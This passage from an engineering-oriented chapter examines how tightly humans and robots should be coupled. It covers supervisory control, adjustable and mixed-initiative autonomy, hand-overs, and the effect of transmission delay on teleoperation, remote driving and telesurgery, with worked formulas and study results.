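### Many machines and few people

Loose coupling can also free people to look after more than one machine. Sheridan, in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Robotics*, cites tracking experiments which suggest that one person finds it very difficult to control several independent tasks at once. But Sheridan also says that one command station can supervise many remote robots, because each needs attention only from time to time. (How many depends on how long each can be left alone, which engineers call its neglect time.)

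McCandlish's results give this some support. Operators who saw the jaws only intermittently seemed to do as well as those with a continuous picture. If glimpses are enough, an operator could look at something else between them, although McCandlish proposed only that several operators might share one video channel.

The Mars missions show that looser coupling does not automatically reduce the number of people needed. In 2022, Perseverance's robotic operations team had about 50 members for one rover and its small helicopter, though most also had other duties. The rover is irreplaceable, and its planners want to get as much science as possible out of every sol. Looser coupling is more likely to save human attention where machines are cheap, their jobs are similar and an occasional failure is acceptable.

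### Human pace

A decision cycle that includes a person can run no faster than that person decides. If a machine needs 0.1 seconds to observe, interpret and act, and a person needs 5 seconds to approve each action, the cycle takes 5.1 seconds. Making the machine ten times faster reduces this only to 5.01 seconds, whereas removing the approval reduces it to 0.1 seconds.

Sheridan makes a similar point about robot arms. Supervisory control helped even when there was no transmission delay, because the remote machine could react faster than its operator to avoid a collision or keep hold of an object.

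In combat, if a force's machines wait for approval at every step, an enemy whose machines don't wait may act faster than the force can respond, as Boyd wanted pilots to do. Supporters of faster military systems therefore want a person to set aims and limits in advance, watch what happens and be able to call a halt, but not approve each action. Military writers often describe this person as "on the loop" instead of "in the loop".

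Speed is a poor measure of a decision's quality, because a force that acts quickly on a false picture of the situation makes its mistakes sooner. Boyd's orient stage therefore matters as much as speed.

Defenders of supervision can reply that they want to speed up only routine decisions, which leaves people more time for difficult ones. On the rovers, for example, software decides within a fraction of a second whether to stop a slipping wheel, while scientists take hours to choose a rock. The people Gaines and colleagues interviewed said the time available for analysing data and making decisions was a significant factor in productivity.

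The reply works when designers can separate routine decisions from consequential ones. They can do so for a rover, since choosing a path around a stone seldom has lasting effects. Separating them is much harder in combat, where the decision commanders most want to speed up may be whether to fire.

### When a machine can work unattended

Supervisory control assumes that the machine can work alone. In March 2024, Perseverance entered ground so rough that its AutoNav software could not find a path through it. For two months, people planned each drive only as far as they could see in the rover's pictures. Those drives averaged 43 metres a sol, compared with 130 metres for drives with AutoNav. The planners could not switch to a joystick, so the rover covered less ground when AutoNav could not guide it.

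The instructions also have to cover the conditions the machine will meet. To study the inside of a rock, Perseverance grinds a flat patch on it and then holds instruments less than 5 centimetres away. Grinding occasionally shatters the rock or shifts the ground, and nobody can predict the exact shape of what remains, so the team always looks at the result first. Automatic checks have cut the work of assessing a target from hours to seconds, but the rover still has to wait for the team on Earth to look before it places the instruments.

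Even a competent machine with good instructions will make mistakes that nobody notices at first. After a fault in March or April 2024, engineers found that one of Perseverance's steering motors had kept turning after its brake should have closed, and older records showed that this had also happened on six previous drives. The team tested a fix on a duplicate rover on Earth and installed it about 100 sols after the fault. The rover could keep working in the meantime because the problem had not yet done serious harm, whereas a car with faulty brakes could not safely wait that long.

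## The case for changing the coupling during a task

A long task may need close steering at one moment and independent work at another. Blaha's fallback to concurrent work is meant to last only while one partner is absent.

In Blaha's example of a shift change, one operator leaves, another arrives, and the machine keeps running in the background. But the machine misses any change that only a person could report. Suppose the operator of a robot arm hears on the way out that one batch of samples is contaminated. The arm's cameras cannot detect contamination, so the arm keeps sorting that batch with the rest. A team that changes its coupling therefore needs a rule for when to do so and a way to catch up afterwards.

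### What triggers a change, and who may make it

Adaptive automation changes how much the machine does while the task is under way. In a car, it would respond to the driver's state and the road, according to *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control* (2025). The aim is to keep drivers involved enough that they neither rely on the automation too much nor neglect it. Roboticists often call the same idea variable autonomy. *Intent-Driven LLM Ensemble Planning for Flexible Multi-Robot Disassembly* (2025) lists context, workload, mission phase and the robot's condition as reasons to change the level of autonomy.

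Some triggers are simple measurements. In *World-Model-Aware Responsibility Allocation in Heterogeneous Logistics Systems* (2026), a central controller hands a decision to a local one when the central controller's latest update is too old, or when local sensor readings differ too much from the central picture. The local controller reports back when it has finished. If neither has a reliable picture, the equipment halts and waits for clearance. Both controllers are machines, but the age of the last update could equally be used to detect when a link to a person has become poor.

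The machine's confidence can also trigger a change in coupling. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) describes systems that blend a person's commands with the machine's and adjust the blend according to the machine's confidence in its estimate of the person's intent. In *MOSAIC* (2026), the phase of the task often triggers the change. Its exploration robots work alone whenever possible, but a scientist may need to choose exactly where to take a measurement. The robot then suspends its mission until it receives the choice.

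Hardin and Goodrich (2009), in *On Using Mixed-Initiative Control*, classify schemes for changing the coupling during a task by who may make the change: only the machine ("adaptive autonomy"), only the supervisor ("adjustable autonomy"), or either ("mixed initiative"). The two parties need not have equal rights. In *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026), a person can take control from the machine without its agreement, but control passes back to the machine only if both agree.

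### Acting, asking or doing nothing

A mixed-initiative machine needs a way to decide whether to step in. Microsoft's Eric Horvitz proposed one in 1999, partly in response to the debate between Shneiderman and Maes. His paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes LookOut, a system that reads each email the user opens and estimates the probability *p* that the user wants to schedule something. It can then open the calendar and fill in an appointment, ask whether the user wants help, or do nothing.

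Each option has one value if the user wants help and another if not. Its expected value is:

*p* × (value if wanted) + (1 − *p*) × (value if unwanted)

The values in this example are invented, on Horvitz's scale from 0 to 1.

| Option | Value if the user wants help | Value if the user does not | Expected value at *p* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

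With these values, LookOut should do nothing if *p* is below one third, act if it is above two thirds, and ask in between. The thresholds change with the situation. An unwanted calendar is more of a nuisance if the user is concentrating on something else, and reducing its value from 0.2 to 0 to reflect this raises the threshold for acting to three quarters.

Horvitz also measured how long people read a message before opening the calendar themselves. They took longer over longer messages, so LookOut waits longer before making its offer when a message is long. If the user ignores a question, LookOut removes it after a time that depends on *p*. The user can also call up LookOut at any time by clicking an icon.

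The paper describes a working system but does not test whether it saved anyone time. The system also handles an easy case, since a user can quickly close an unwanted calendar. Applying the same calculation to a car would require assigning a value to a collision and reliably estimating its probability.

### Taking over part of the work

Sliding autonomy lets a person take over some of a machine's work and later return it. *Coordinated Multiagent Teams and Sliding Autonomy for Large-Scale Assembly* (Sellner, Heger and colleagues, 2006) describes a test of it on three robots that built a square frame from beams and connectors. One robot carried the cameras, one held the connectors still, and one inserted the beams.

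Their software divides most tasks into doing and checking, and a person can take over either part. Sometimes the cameras are not precise enough to show whether a beam is fully inserted, so a person can judge this from the video while the robot pushes. If the cameras can no longer detect a marker, the person can choose where to point them while the software checks for the marker. The person can thus be tightly coupled to one part of one robot's work while the other robots carry on.

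The software decides whether to request help by comparing expected times. If the robot makes the next attempt, the expected time is:

*P* × *t*<sub>success</sub> + (1 − *P*) × (*t*<sub>failure</sub> + *t*<sub>rest</sub>)

Here *P* is the robot's chance of success, and *t*<sub>rest</sub> is the time needed to finish the job after a failure. Suppose the robot succeeds three times in four and takes 60 seconds when it does. When it fails, the attempt takes 100 seconds and finishing the job takes another 120. The expected time is 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 220 = 100 seconds, so the software should ask for help at once if the person would need less time.

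Sellner and colleagues tried two versions. In one, the operator did something else with the screens off until the robots asked for help. In the other, the operator watched throughout and could also step in unasked. They had hoped to recruit novices, but after 14 hours of training, novices still took three times as long as experts, so two project members served as operators.

The robots working alone succeeded in 75 per cent of attempts to assemble one side of the frame. Operators controlling everything by hand succeeded in 96 per cent on average, but took 729 to 911 seconds, compared with 437 to 492 seconds for the arrangements that used autonomy. Both versions of sliding autonomy were about as fast as the robots alone and generally succeeded more often. But one operator did no better than the robots alone when waiting for the robots to ask for help, which they could do only for problems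 they had detected.

### Different levels at different stages

The coupling can also vary within a single decision cycle. In the Dutch naval study *Designing by Degree*, van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2026) examined how an operator might supervise a fleet of uncrewed boats. They used an eight-level scale of automation, from a person doing everything to a machine that accepts a mission and cannot be contacted again.

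Two naval experts tried interfaces for two of the levels in a scenario that grew more urgent. At level 4, the software proposes tasks and the person chooses among them. At level 6, the person sets goals, and the software picks tasks and starts them before the person can intervene. The experts did not prefer either level for the whole scenario, so the researchers combined the two and showed the result to two more experts.

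In the combined design, the software gathers and filters information at level 6. It also makes a first interpretation, but the operator can look at the unfiltered data. It then ranks possible actions and explains the ranking, which the operator can overrule. Routine manoeuvres, such as keeping the boats apart, start automatically, while critical ones need approval.

The four experts favoured different levels at different stages of the cycle. This gives designers a reason to try mixed levels, but the preferences of four people are little evidence that mixed levels work better. Van Tuijn and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully evaluated the claimed benefits.

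### Cheaper coordination under load

People already switch to coordination methods that take less thought when they are busy and return to more thorough ones when they have time, according to earlier research cited in *A Graph-Based Conceptual Modeling Framework to Design for Human–Robot Coordination* (IJtsma and Hargis, 2026). Butchibabu (2016) distinguishes explicit coordination, in which people respond to requests, from implicit coordination, in which they anticipate what teammates need. For example, a nurse coordinates implicitly by handing over the next instrument so that the surgeon doesn't have to ask for it.

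The evidence comes largely from Entin and Serfaty's 1999 experiment, *Adaptive Team Coordination*, in which teams trained to make this shift under stress improved more than a control group. But those teams could draw on a shared understanding of the task and of one another. If a robot cannot anticipate its partner's needs, the person has to do most of the coordinating.

IJtsma and Hargis simulated a remote operator and a robot vehicle crossing debris in a nuclear plant. Over 135 runs, they varied how far ahead the pair planned, from 2.5 to 20 metres, and how old a route could get before it needed updating. Planning further ahead reduced the number of messages because each route stayed useful for longer. If the pair updated the route too rarely for the distance planned, the robot drove onto unsafe ground.

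A busy operator could therefore save effort by planning further ahead, if smoke or dust does not hide the route. The simulated partners acted instantly and made no mistakes, so real teams would probably need more coordination than the simulated ones.

The model also suggests that coordination can sometimes become easier when the person takes over more of the work. It predicts the heaviest load when the person plans the route but the robot still locates itself and the obstacles. If the person does all three tasks, fewer pieces of information have to pass between the person and the robot.

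### Joining the loops again

When a partner returns to a task, the two sides may have different information about it. If an operator comes back to the sorting arm after half an hour, for example, the arm should first pause somewhere safe so that nothing changes while the operator catches up.

They then compare what has changed in the world. The arm reports which samples it has moved and what went wrong, and the operator adds what the cameras could not show, such as the contaminated batch. The order of updating matters. In IJtsma and Hargis's simulation, if a route is too old to use, the software first updates any outdated obstacle information the route depends on, then updates the route, and then chooses the next waypoint.

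A recording can help the operator catch up. Sellner and colleagues showed 32 people either a still picture or a replay of the last 5, 10 or 20 seconds, then had them work out why a robot had asked for help. People answered fastest after 5 to 10 seconds of replay but most accurately after 20, so a designer has to weigh speed against accuracy when choosing the length of the replay.

Next, the operator has to state the current goal, even if it seems obvious. The laboratory may now want the urgent samples first, or may have cancelled the job, and the arm cannot infer either change from the samples on the table.

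The two sides then go through the commands that the arm has accepted but not finished and any still in transit. "Move tray 3 to the oven" is still pending if the tray is waiting and somebody still wants it heated. The command has expired if a colleague has already taken the tray away, or if the tray was due in the oven by ten o'clock and it is now half past. An ordinary message queue would deliver an expired command anyway. Designers can prevent this by attaching a time limit and conditions to each command and having the arm check them just before it acts. The operator cancels the expired commands, confirms the rest, and resumes control with a small movement to check that the arm responds as expected.

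Returning control to the machine can be harder. If the operator has done only the agreed task, Sellner's robots can detect that it is complete and continue. If the operator has also done something else, the robots would need to infer why and make a new plan, which Sellner and colleagues left for future research. When an operator tried to return a task, their software also usually handed it straight back, because it recalculated who was better at the task and again selected the person.

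### The cost of switching

A common objection to changing the coupling is that it can cause mode confusion, in which a person misunderstands what the machine is set to do or who is in control. For example, an operator may expect a boat to wait for approval when it is already free to act. Van Tuijn and colleagues list this as a drawback of their design. Their remedies are to display the current mode, let the crew configure modes beforehand, and lock critical actions so that nobody can make them automatic during the mission.

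The design also shows the operator a countdown for vetoing a critical action. As described, the action goes ahead if the operator approves it or if the countdown runs out, so a distracted operator could let it proceed by missing the countdown. Locking this mode would not solve the problem unless the designers also stopped treating an expired countdown as approval.

The human and the machine may also try to take control at the same time. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (2019) calls this a "conflict for control". In an experiment with a real robot, operators often explored away from the route they had given it. The switching software had no information about this change of goal, and operators who found its interventions intrusive overrode them.

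Hand-overs may also come at a bad time, because a machine tends to request help when the situation is already difficult. Sellner's software did not check whether the operator was busy, so several robots could request help at once and then wait. Skilled operators were likely to receive more requests, and one of the two found the interruptions frustrating. Horvitz's approach of waiting until the user is ready works for a calendar, but a robot at risk of dropping a beam has to request help early enough for the person to regain control, or be able to hold the beam safely in the meantime.

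Hardin and Goodrich measured how much effort it takes to manage changes. In their second experiment, 18 people each supervised 200 simulated searchers looking for five missing people. The searchers could sweep an area broadly or search a small part closely, and the supervisor judged whether the objects the searchers found belonged to a missing person.

| Who could change the searchers' role | Searchers' idle time | Average time to judge an object (simulation steps) |
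|---|---|---|
| Searchers only | None | 163 |
| Supervisor only | 18% | 923 |
| Either | None | 550 |

When only the supervisor could make changes, searchers stood idle because the supervisor was busy or had not noticed that they had finished. Letting searchers change roles too removed the idle time and reduced the supervisor's management work. The searchers-only arrangement judged objects fastest and covered almost 90 per cent of the ground, but it found the fewest missing people. The other two arrangements found more people, in about equal numbers, so the supervisors' judgement was worth the added effort.

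Hardin and Goodrich think mixed initiative worked because the searchers could make progress without waiting and the display made it easy to redirect many of them. A team without those advantages might do worse.

Another reply is to include a penalty for switching in the rule for changing control. In a simplified version of the rule in *Principled Authority Switching*, with single numbers in place of matrices, the machine keeps control while the advantage of human control is less than *H*/*p*. *H* is the penalty, set by the designer, and *p* is the person's tendency to override the machine. If *H* is 2, the advantage must reach 4 when *p* is 0.5, but only 2.5 when *p* is 0.8. The designer can discourage needless changes by raising *H*, although this also delays useful ones.

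### Testing a team before building it

Testing every arrangement with real people and finished machines would be expensive. In *Abstract Models of Human-AI Teams* (2025), Langley and MacLellan proposed simulating a team's work without building the AI or recruiting people. They use a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move through a network of steps.

In their example game, three players search for separate objects and then meet at a tower. Each token represents a player, and no player can go on to the next level until all three have reached the tower. The designer sets how fast each player works and how likely each step is to succeed, then runs the simulation repeatedly to predict how long the team will take and how often it will succeed. This can show, for instance, whether one slow player holds up the rest.

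The work is at an early stage. The model can show what players lose by waiting at a meeting point, but it does not yet include communication between them, so it cannot compare a team that talks constantly with one that exchanges occasional messages.

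## How much delay a tight loop can bear

A team that can change its coupling needs to know when a tight loop has become too slow to be worth keeping. Some engineers once expected transmission delay to make remote manipulation impossible. McCandlish recounts that William Ferrell of MIT found people could still do the work, though a complex task might take intolerably long.

### Move-and-wait

In *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, Sheridan and Ferrell (1963) asked operators to pick up a small block with a pair of motor-driven fingers that could move in two directions and grip. The operators could see the fingers but not the control that drove them. Each command took effect at once or after 1.0, 2.1 or 3.2 seconds. Because the operators watched the fingers directly, these figures are also the round-trip delays.

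Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, went on to study more complex tasks. Most operators began, without instruction, to stop after each movement and wait to see its result, a strategy Ferrell called "move-and-wait". Each movement was "open loop", meaning the operator got no feedback while making it.

This habit makes the cost of delay easy to predict. At every stop the operator loses one delay plus the time needed to react, so roughly:

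completion time = *t*<sub>0</sub> + *N*(*t*<sub>r</sub> + *T*)

Here *t*<sub>0</sub> is the time the task takes without delay, *N* is the number of waits, *T* is the round-trip delay, and *t*<sub>r</sub> is the reaction time, which Sheridan and Ferrell set at 0.2 seconds. Ferrell could accurately predict how long the task would take with delay from trials without it. The number of waits rose with the logarithm of the ratio of the distance moved to the permitted error, so each halving of the permitted error added about the same number of waits.

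Farajiparvar, Ying and Pandya (2020), in *A Brief Survey of Telerobotic Time Delay Mitigation*, give a fuller version:

completion time = *t*<sub>r</sub> + Σ(*t*<sub>m</sub> + *t*<sub>w</sub>) + *N*(*t*<sub>r</sub> + *T*) + *t*<sub>g</sub> + *T*

The sum adds the duration of each movement, *t*<sub>m</sub>, and the pause after it, *t*<sub>w</sub>. Grasping the object takes *t*<sub>g</sub>. These terms and the first *t*<sub>r</sub> roughly make up the undelayed time. The final *T* is one more delay before the operator can see that the grasp has worked.

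Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, repeated Ferrell's test but replaced the very simple mechanical fingers with an arm that could move and turn in every direction. Black delayed the picture by running one tape through two video recorders. The first recorded the camera's view, and the second played it back from a point 26.25 inches further along. The tape moved at 7.5 inches per second, so the picture arrived 3.5 seconds late.

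Three students who had never used such an arm practised for four and a half hours and then completed 360 trials, half of them with the delay. They stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another, and lowered a plate with a hole in it over a peg. All three adopted move-and-wait without being told about it. The delay made the tasks take about ten times as long, and completion time rose almost linearly with the number of waits.

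Operators spent most of the added time on the final positioning. With the plate, for example, Black compared a hole twice as wide as the peg with one a quarter wider. The size of the hole made little difference without delay, but with delay the smaller hole took significantly longer, probably because fine corrections that an operator normally makes in an instant now took 3.5 seconds each.

Waiting was also hard work because the operators had to hold the control still for the whole delay. Even breathing could shift it, so Black recommended a brake. The operators could not feel what the arm touched, and sometimes pressed its jaws so hard against the table that it could not move sideways. They might then waste several moves and waits before discovering why nothing was happening.

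### When one command becomes quicker

The formula can also show when supervisory control starts to save time. For example, moving a part to a tray by hand might take an operator 6 seconds without delay and require 5 waits with delay. Each wait adds a 0.2-second reaction and the delay *T*, so the total is 6 + 5(0.2 + *T*), or 7 + 5*T* seconds.

The operator could instead send a single command, which takes 8 seconds to compose and 6 to execute, and then wait one delay for the result. That takes 14 + *T* seconds. The two totals are equal when *T* is 1.75 seconds, and the command is quicker at any longer delay.

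| Round-trip delay (seconds) | By hand (seconds) | One command (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.5 | 14.5 |
| 1.75 | 15.75 | 15.75 |
| 3 | 22 | 17 |
| 6 | 37 | 20 |

If the operator also needs a final delay to check the finished job by hand, as in the fuller formula, the break-even delay falls to 1.4 seconds. The number of waits affects it even more. With everything else unchanged, the command is better for a job with 15 waits once the delay reaches about 0.36 seconds, while direct control is better for a job with 2 waits up to a delay of 7.6 seconds.

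The example assumes the command works the first time. If one attempt in four fails, and the operator has to compose the command again after each failure, the average time per command rises by a third and the break-even point moves from 1.75 to about 3.2 seconds. A command is also worth sending only if it replaces several waits, and McCandlish's operators kept waiting even when they used the automatic routines.

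### Why continuous steering overshoots

Operators could avoid waiting by steering continuously, but the delay then makes them overshoot. Suppose that an operator moves an arm towards a target at a speed proportional to the distance that still appears on the screen. If *x* is the arm's distance from the target, then:

d*x*/d*t* = −*K* *x*(*t* − *T*)

Engineers call this an integrating loop, because the arm's position is the running total of its past movements. The gain, *K*, is how strongly the operator responds to an error. If *K* is 2 per second, the operator moves the arm at 2 centimetres per second for every centimetre of visible error.

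Suppose the arm starts 10 centimetres from the target and the delay is half a second. For the first half second, the screen shows an arm that has not moved, so the operator drives it at 20 centimetres per second and it reaches the target. The picture then begins to change, and the operator slows down as the visible error shrinks, but the arm stops 5 centimetres past the target. Each later swing is about half the size of the one before, and the arm eventually settles.

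With a delay of one second and the same gain, the arm overshoots the target by 15 centimetres, leaving it further away than when it started, and the swings then keep growing.

This simple loop is stable only if *K* × *T* is less than π/2, or about 1.57. The product is 1 in the first case and 2 in the second. At exactly π/2, the arm swings back and forth forever, and the delay is a quarter of the time a full swing takes. As the arm crosses the target, the screen shows it at its furthest point, so the operator pushes hardest when no push is needed.

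The operator can restore stability by responding more gently. To avoid any overshoot, *K* × *T* must be no more than about 0.37. With a 3-second delay, this limits the operator to moving the arm at about 1.2 millimetres per second for each centimetre of error. Move-and-wait is often more practical, because the operator makes a whole correction at once and waits to see the result before making another.

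A person's gain varies, so π/2 is not an exact limit for human operators, but the general constraint still applies. *Performance constraints and compensation for teleoperation with delay* describes this constraint as a limit on bandwidth, or how fast a movement the loop can follow, and supports the analysis with an experiment in which a person tracked a moving target.

Delay causes a further problem if the arm returns forces to the operator's hand, as many laboratory arms do. A late force can push the hand, and the control sends that movement to the arm as a new command. The arm's response then returns as another late force. Ferrell had shown in 1966 that this could make the system unstable. Black therefore switched off force feedback and suggested showing contact forces on the screen instead.

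### Fractions of a second

People can adapt to delays of a few seconds by stopping to wait, but delays too short for deliberate waiting can also slow them down. In *Lag as a Determinant of Human Performance in Interactive Systems*, MacKenzie and Ware (1993) had eight people use a mouse to move a cursor onto targets of various widths, with the cursor responding after 8.3, 25, 75 or 225 milliseconds.

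| Lag (milliseconds) | Average movement time (milliseconds) | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| 8.3 | 911 | 3.6% |
| 25 | 934 | 3.6% |
| 75 | 1,059 | 4.9% |
| 225 | 1,493 | 11.3% |

The longest lag therefore added more than twice its own length to the average movement, and the error rate tripled. MacKenzie and Ware explained this with Fitts' law, which predicts pointing time from an index of difficulty, *ID*. For a target of width *W* at a distance *A*:

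*ID* = log<sub>2</sub>(*A*/*W* + 1)

They found that movement time in milliseconds was approximately:

*MT* = 230 + (169 + lag) × *ID*

The lag multiplies the difficulty because people reach a target through a series of smaller movements, and lag slows each one. A 225-millisecond lag adds about 0.36 seconds to the time taken to reach the easiest target in the experiment (*ID* 1.58), but 1.35 seconds for the hardest (*ID* 6.02). The formula closely resembles Ferrell's, with difficulty in place of the number of waits. *Reaching for objects in VR displays* (Ware and Balakrishnan, 1994) describes a later experiment in which fairly small lags could likewise do considerable harm when the targets were small.

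Later researchers have tested the formula over a wider range of lags. *The Effect of Latency on Movement Time in Path-steering* (Yamanaka and Stuerzlinger, 2024) describes a mouse experiment in which the formula fitted well with added lags of 300 milliseconds to 2 seconds. It fitted poorly in another experiment with added lags of 80 milliseconds or less, perhaps because people did not notice them. The 1993 equipment probably had more than 60 milliseconds of lag that MacKenzie and Ware had not counted, so their participants would have experienced longer lags than the table lists. Correcting for this would change the numbers in the formula but not its shape.

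Such hidden lag matters in robotics too. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026), on collecting data with remotely operated robots, includes in the delay the time needed to send a command, process it, move the robot and return the picture. If several parts of the robot must move together, the slowest part determines the delay. It therefore recommends measuring the time from sending a command until the robot actually moves, instead of relying on the software's running time.

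In an experiment with up to 200 milliseconds of delay added to the loop, operators aiming at a 2-centimetre target overshot it, paused for feedback and reversed, and took longer to finish. Reducing the total delay below about 100 milliseconds brought little further improvement.

Move-and-wait can begin at delays as short as 0.25 seconds. In *A Rate-Controlled Teleoperator Task With Simulated Transport Delays*, Pennington (1983) asked four people to insert a probe into holes with a simulated arm, and they switched to move-and-wait at that delay. Completion time then rose linearly with delay up to the longest delay of 2 seconds, but alignment stayed as accurate as before.

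Pennington had told the participants that accuracy mattered more than speed, which encouraged them to wait. The dimensions of the task also help explain why they did so this early. In one control mode, the probe moved at 5 centimetres per second for as long as the operator held a switch. During a 0.25-second delay it travelled 1.25 centimetres, almost the 1.3-centimetre radius of a hole. An operator who released the switch on seeing the probe at the centre would therefore stop it at the edge.

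### Driving

A driver is less free to stop and wait. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car travels 4.2 metres in 300 milliseconds, so a remote driver with that delay sees the road as it looked from about a car's length back. The driver's command also takes time to reach the wheels.

*The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025) tested people driving a mobile robot with six levels of delay. Speed and accuracy both first became significantly worse between 200 and 300 milliseconds. The researchers interpret the lower speed as a deliberate attempt to keep the robot under control, but accuracy still fell.

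Older experiments on drawing involved a similar compromise. In one by Colin Drury, described by Yamanaka and Stuerzlinger, people traced a circular path while the room lights went on and off, and they had to stop during the dark periods to avoid leaving the path. *Models of the effect of teleoperation transmission delay on robot movement time* extends Drury's model to a robot on a straight path and predicts that its travel time rises in proportion to the delay, as Scholcover and Gillan had found in a 2018 experiment. Yamanaka and Stuerzlinger found a similar effect in online experiments where people steered a cursor along narrow paths.

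These results come from slow robots and cursors, and a car on a public road is a harder case. A remote driver who slows to allow for delay may obstruct the traffic behind, and other road users keep moving even if the driver stops. Ji, van den Boom and colleagues (2024) also point out that the delay varies with location, network congestion and weather, and that each driver's reaction time adds to it. They propose an automatic "act-and-wait" strategy to stabilise the remote driver's control. A car that steers itself and asks a person only for advice does not depend on the delay in the same way.

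### Surgery

Surgeons have operated successfully over long distances, but with fairly short delays. In 2001 a team in New York removed the gall bladder of a patient in Strasbourg with a delay of 155 milliseconds. A Canadian programme later treated 22 patients from a hospital more than 400 kilometres away, with delays of 135 to 140 milliseconds. A second surgeon was with the patient each time. No operation had a major complication, and all the patients recovered uneventfully.

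*Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency* includes these cases in its survey of earlier work. They show that surgery is feasible with a delay of about 150 milliseconds, but cannot show how much more delay would be safe.

Laboratory estimates of the tolerable delay differ widely. In *Maximum acceptable communication delay for the realization of telesurgery*, 34 people with different levels of experience used a surgical robot with delays of up to 300 milliseconds. They were slower at 70 milliseconds than with no delay. Their performance was similar at 70 and 100 milliseconds, then worsened as the delay grew. With delays of up to 100 milliseconds, experienced robotic surgeons did at least as well as the less experienced groups did with no delay.

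Other studies report that longer delays are acceptable. Farajiparvar and colleagues describe a test of robotic stent placement over more than 100 miles, in which delays of 100 to 250 milliseconds made no significant difference and 400 milliseconds was still acceptable. *Communication Requirements in 5G-Enabled Healthcare Applications* reports a limit of about 600 milliseconds from tests between two Canadian cities and a limit of 700 milliseconds from a test between Baltimore and Singapore. *A Review of Robotic Surgery* describes delays of up to 200 milliseconds as ideal because surgeons hardly notice them, and reports that performance declines above 300 milliseconds.

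Some of this disagreement is about what counts as a limit. A delay can measurably slow surgeons before they notice it, and they may notice it but still complete the task. The tasks also differ between studies. The 34-person study used a "dynamic environment", and its researchers suspected that static environments in earlier studies had made delay seem less harmful. Asif, Javaid and colleagues (2026) ask in *Latency thresholds in telesurgery* whether current clinical claims are too optimistic.

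*Determining the Threshold* examined much longer delays, using an industrial arm in Cincinnati instead of a surgical robot. Operators guided a marker through eight gates around a square with sides of about 10 centimetres. In the first test, which was two-dimensional, five people controlled the arm from California over a link with a delay of about 0.25 seconds, and the researchers added up to 1.5 seconds more. The operators' errors rose most sharply between 1 and 1.5 seconds.

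Twelve people then followed a three-dimensional path with added delays of up to 2.5 seconds. When the delays came in increasing order, the operators were faster at 2 and 2.5 seconds than at 1.5, apparently because they had learned the task. When the researchers shuffled the order, the operators took longest at 2.5 seconds, but their errors showed no clear trend because they had slowed down to stay accurate.

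The researchers then gave participants 90 seconds and used sounds and pictures to cue when to reach each gate. Errors now rose steadily with the delay, and some people could not finish in time. Experienced operators were more accurate than novices. The researchers put the threshold at 1.5 to 2 seconds, and reported that operators alternated between moving and pausing when the delay exceeded 1.5 seconds. The actual delays were 250 to 500 milliseconds longer, because these figures exclude the video's own delay.

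This threshold is too high to apply directly to patients. Unlike tissue, the path did not move or bleed, and mistakes did no damage. The equipment also lacked a surgical robot's magnification and scaled-down movements, which might make either the delay or the task easier to manage. The timed test is the most useful part for surgery because it shows that operators who seem accurate despite a delay may depend on having unlimited time.

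### How much is too much

The distance something moves during one delay gives a first estimate of whether a person can steer it continuously. If Pennington's probe had moved at 1 centimetre per second, it would have travelled only 0.25 centimetres before the operator saw where it was, well within the radius of the hole. Operators can therefore tolerate more delay by slowing down, if the task allows it. The movement of other things also matters, because slowing a car does not slow a pedestrian who steps into the road.

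If everything stays where the operator left it, the number of corrections matters more. Black gives a round trip of 5 to 6 seconds for signals sent to the Moon through a relay satellite, about twice the travel time of a direct signal. Five waits would add 26 to 31 seconds to a job, including reaction time, which may be acceptable for moving one rock. Fifty waits would add more than four minutes, and the operator would have good reason to let a computer near the arm make the corrections.

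A delay is too long for continuous steering when the situation can change by more than the permitted error before the operator sees the change. Move-and-wait can still work if the situation doesn't change during each wait, but it is impractical when the waits take longer than the task allows. A surgeon may be able to pause for two seconds before tying a knot, but not while stopping a bleed.

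## Whether prediction and control design can hide the delay

Engineers have tried three main ways to keep a tight loop over a slow link. A predictive display lets the operator steer a simulated machine that responds at once. Passive force feedback lets the operator feel contact without making the arm unstable. Teleprogramming turns the operator's movements in a simulation into short commands, which the real robot carries out and checks on its own.

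Much of this work began with robots in Earth orbit. *Teleoperation With Time Delay* (Penin and Matsumoto, 2002) puts the usual round-trip delay for these robots at 5 to 7 seconds. The delay comes mainly from data processing at relay stations, as the robots may be only a few hundred kilometres up.

### Steering a simulated machine

In a predictive display, a computer near the operator runs a model of the robot and its surroundings. The operator moves the simulated robot and sees the result immediately. The same commands go to the real robot, which repeats the movement a few seconds later. The operator no longer has to move and wait, as long as the real robot does what the model did.

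The real robot does not have to follow at the same pace. Penin and Matsumoto describe a "time clutch", which lets the operator move quickly through easy parts of a task and slowly through difficult ones, and a "position clutch", which lets the operator rehearse a movement before sending it.

Germany's ROTEX experiment tested a predictive display with a small robot arm aboard the Space Shuttle Columbia in 1993. The arm had six joints and worked inside a closed cell, and its gripper carried laser range finders, force sensors and two tiny cameras. Because the delay was 5 to 7 seconds, operators on the ground used a three-dimensional simulation of the arm, the cell and the expected sensor readings, as Reintsema, Landzettel and Hirzinger explain in *DLR's Advanced Telerobotic Concepts and Experiments for On-Orbit Servicing*. (DLR is the German Aerospace Center.) The robot assembled a small truss,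 disconnected and reconnected a replaceable unit, and caught a floating object.

Before the catch, a person steered the arm until its cameras could see the object. Automatic control then took over, and the grasp lasted about 11 seconds, according to Dyna-Vision's *H.2.6 Rotex German SpaceLab D2 onboard Space Shuttle Columbia*. Computers on the ground analysed the pictures, measured the delay and predicted where the object would be when each command arrived. Fagerer (1994) credits a joint team of people and computers, with the computers handling the delayed feedback because people find it hard.

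The object suited prediction because nothing touched it and its motion followed simple laws. Penin and Matsumoto note that prediction is much harder once a robot touches something. DLR's *ROTEX (1988–1993)* also attributes the experiment's success to the gripper and the robot's own use of its sensors, so the experiment does not show how much the predictive display achieved by itself.

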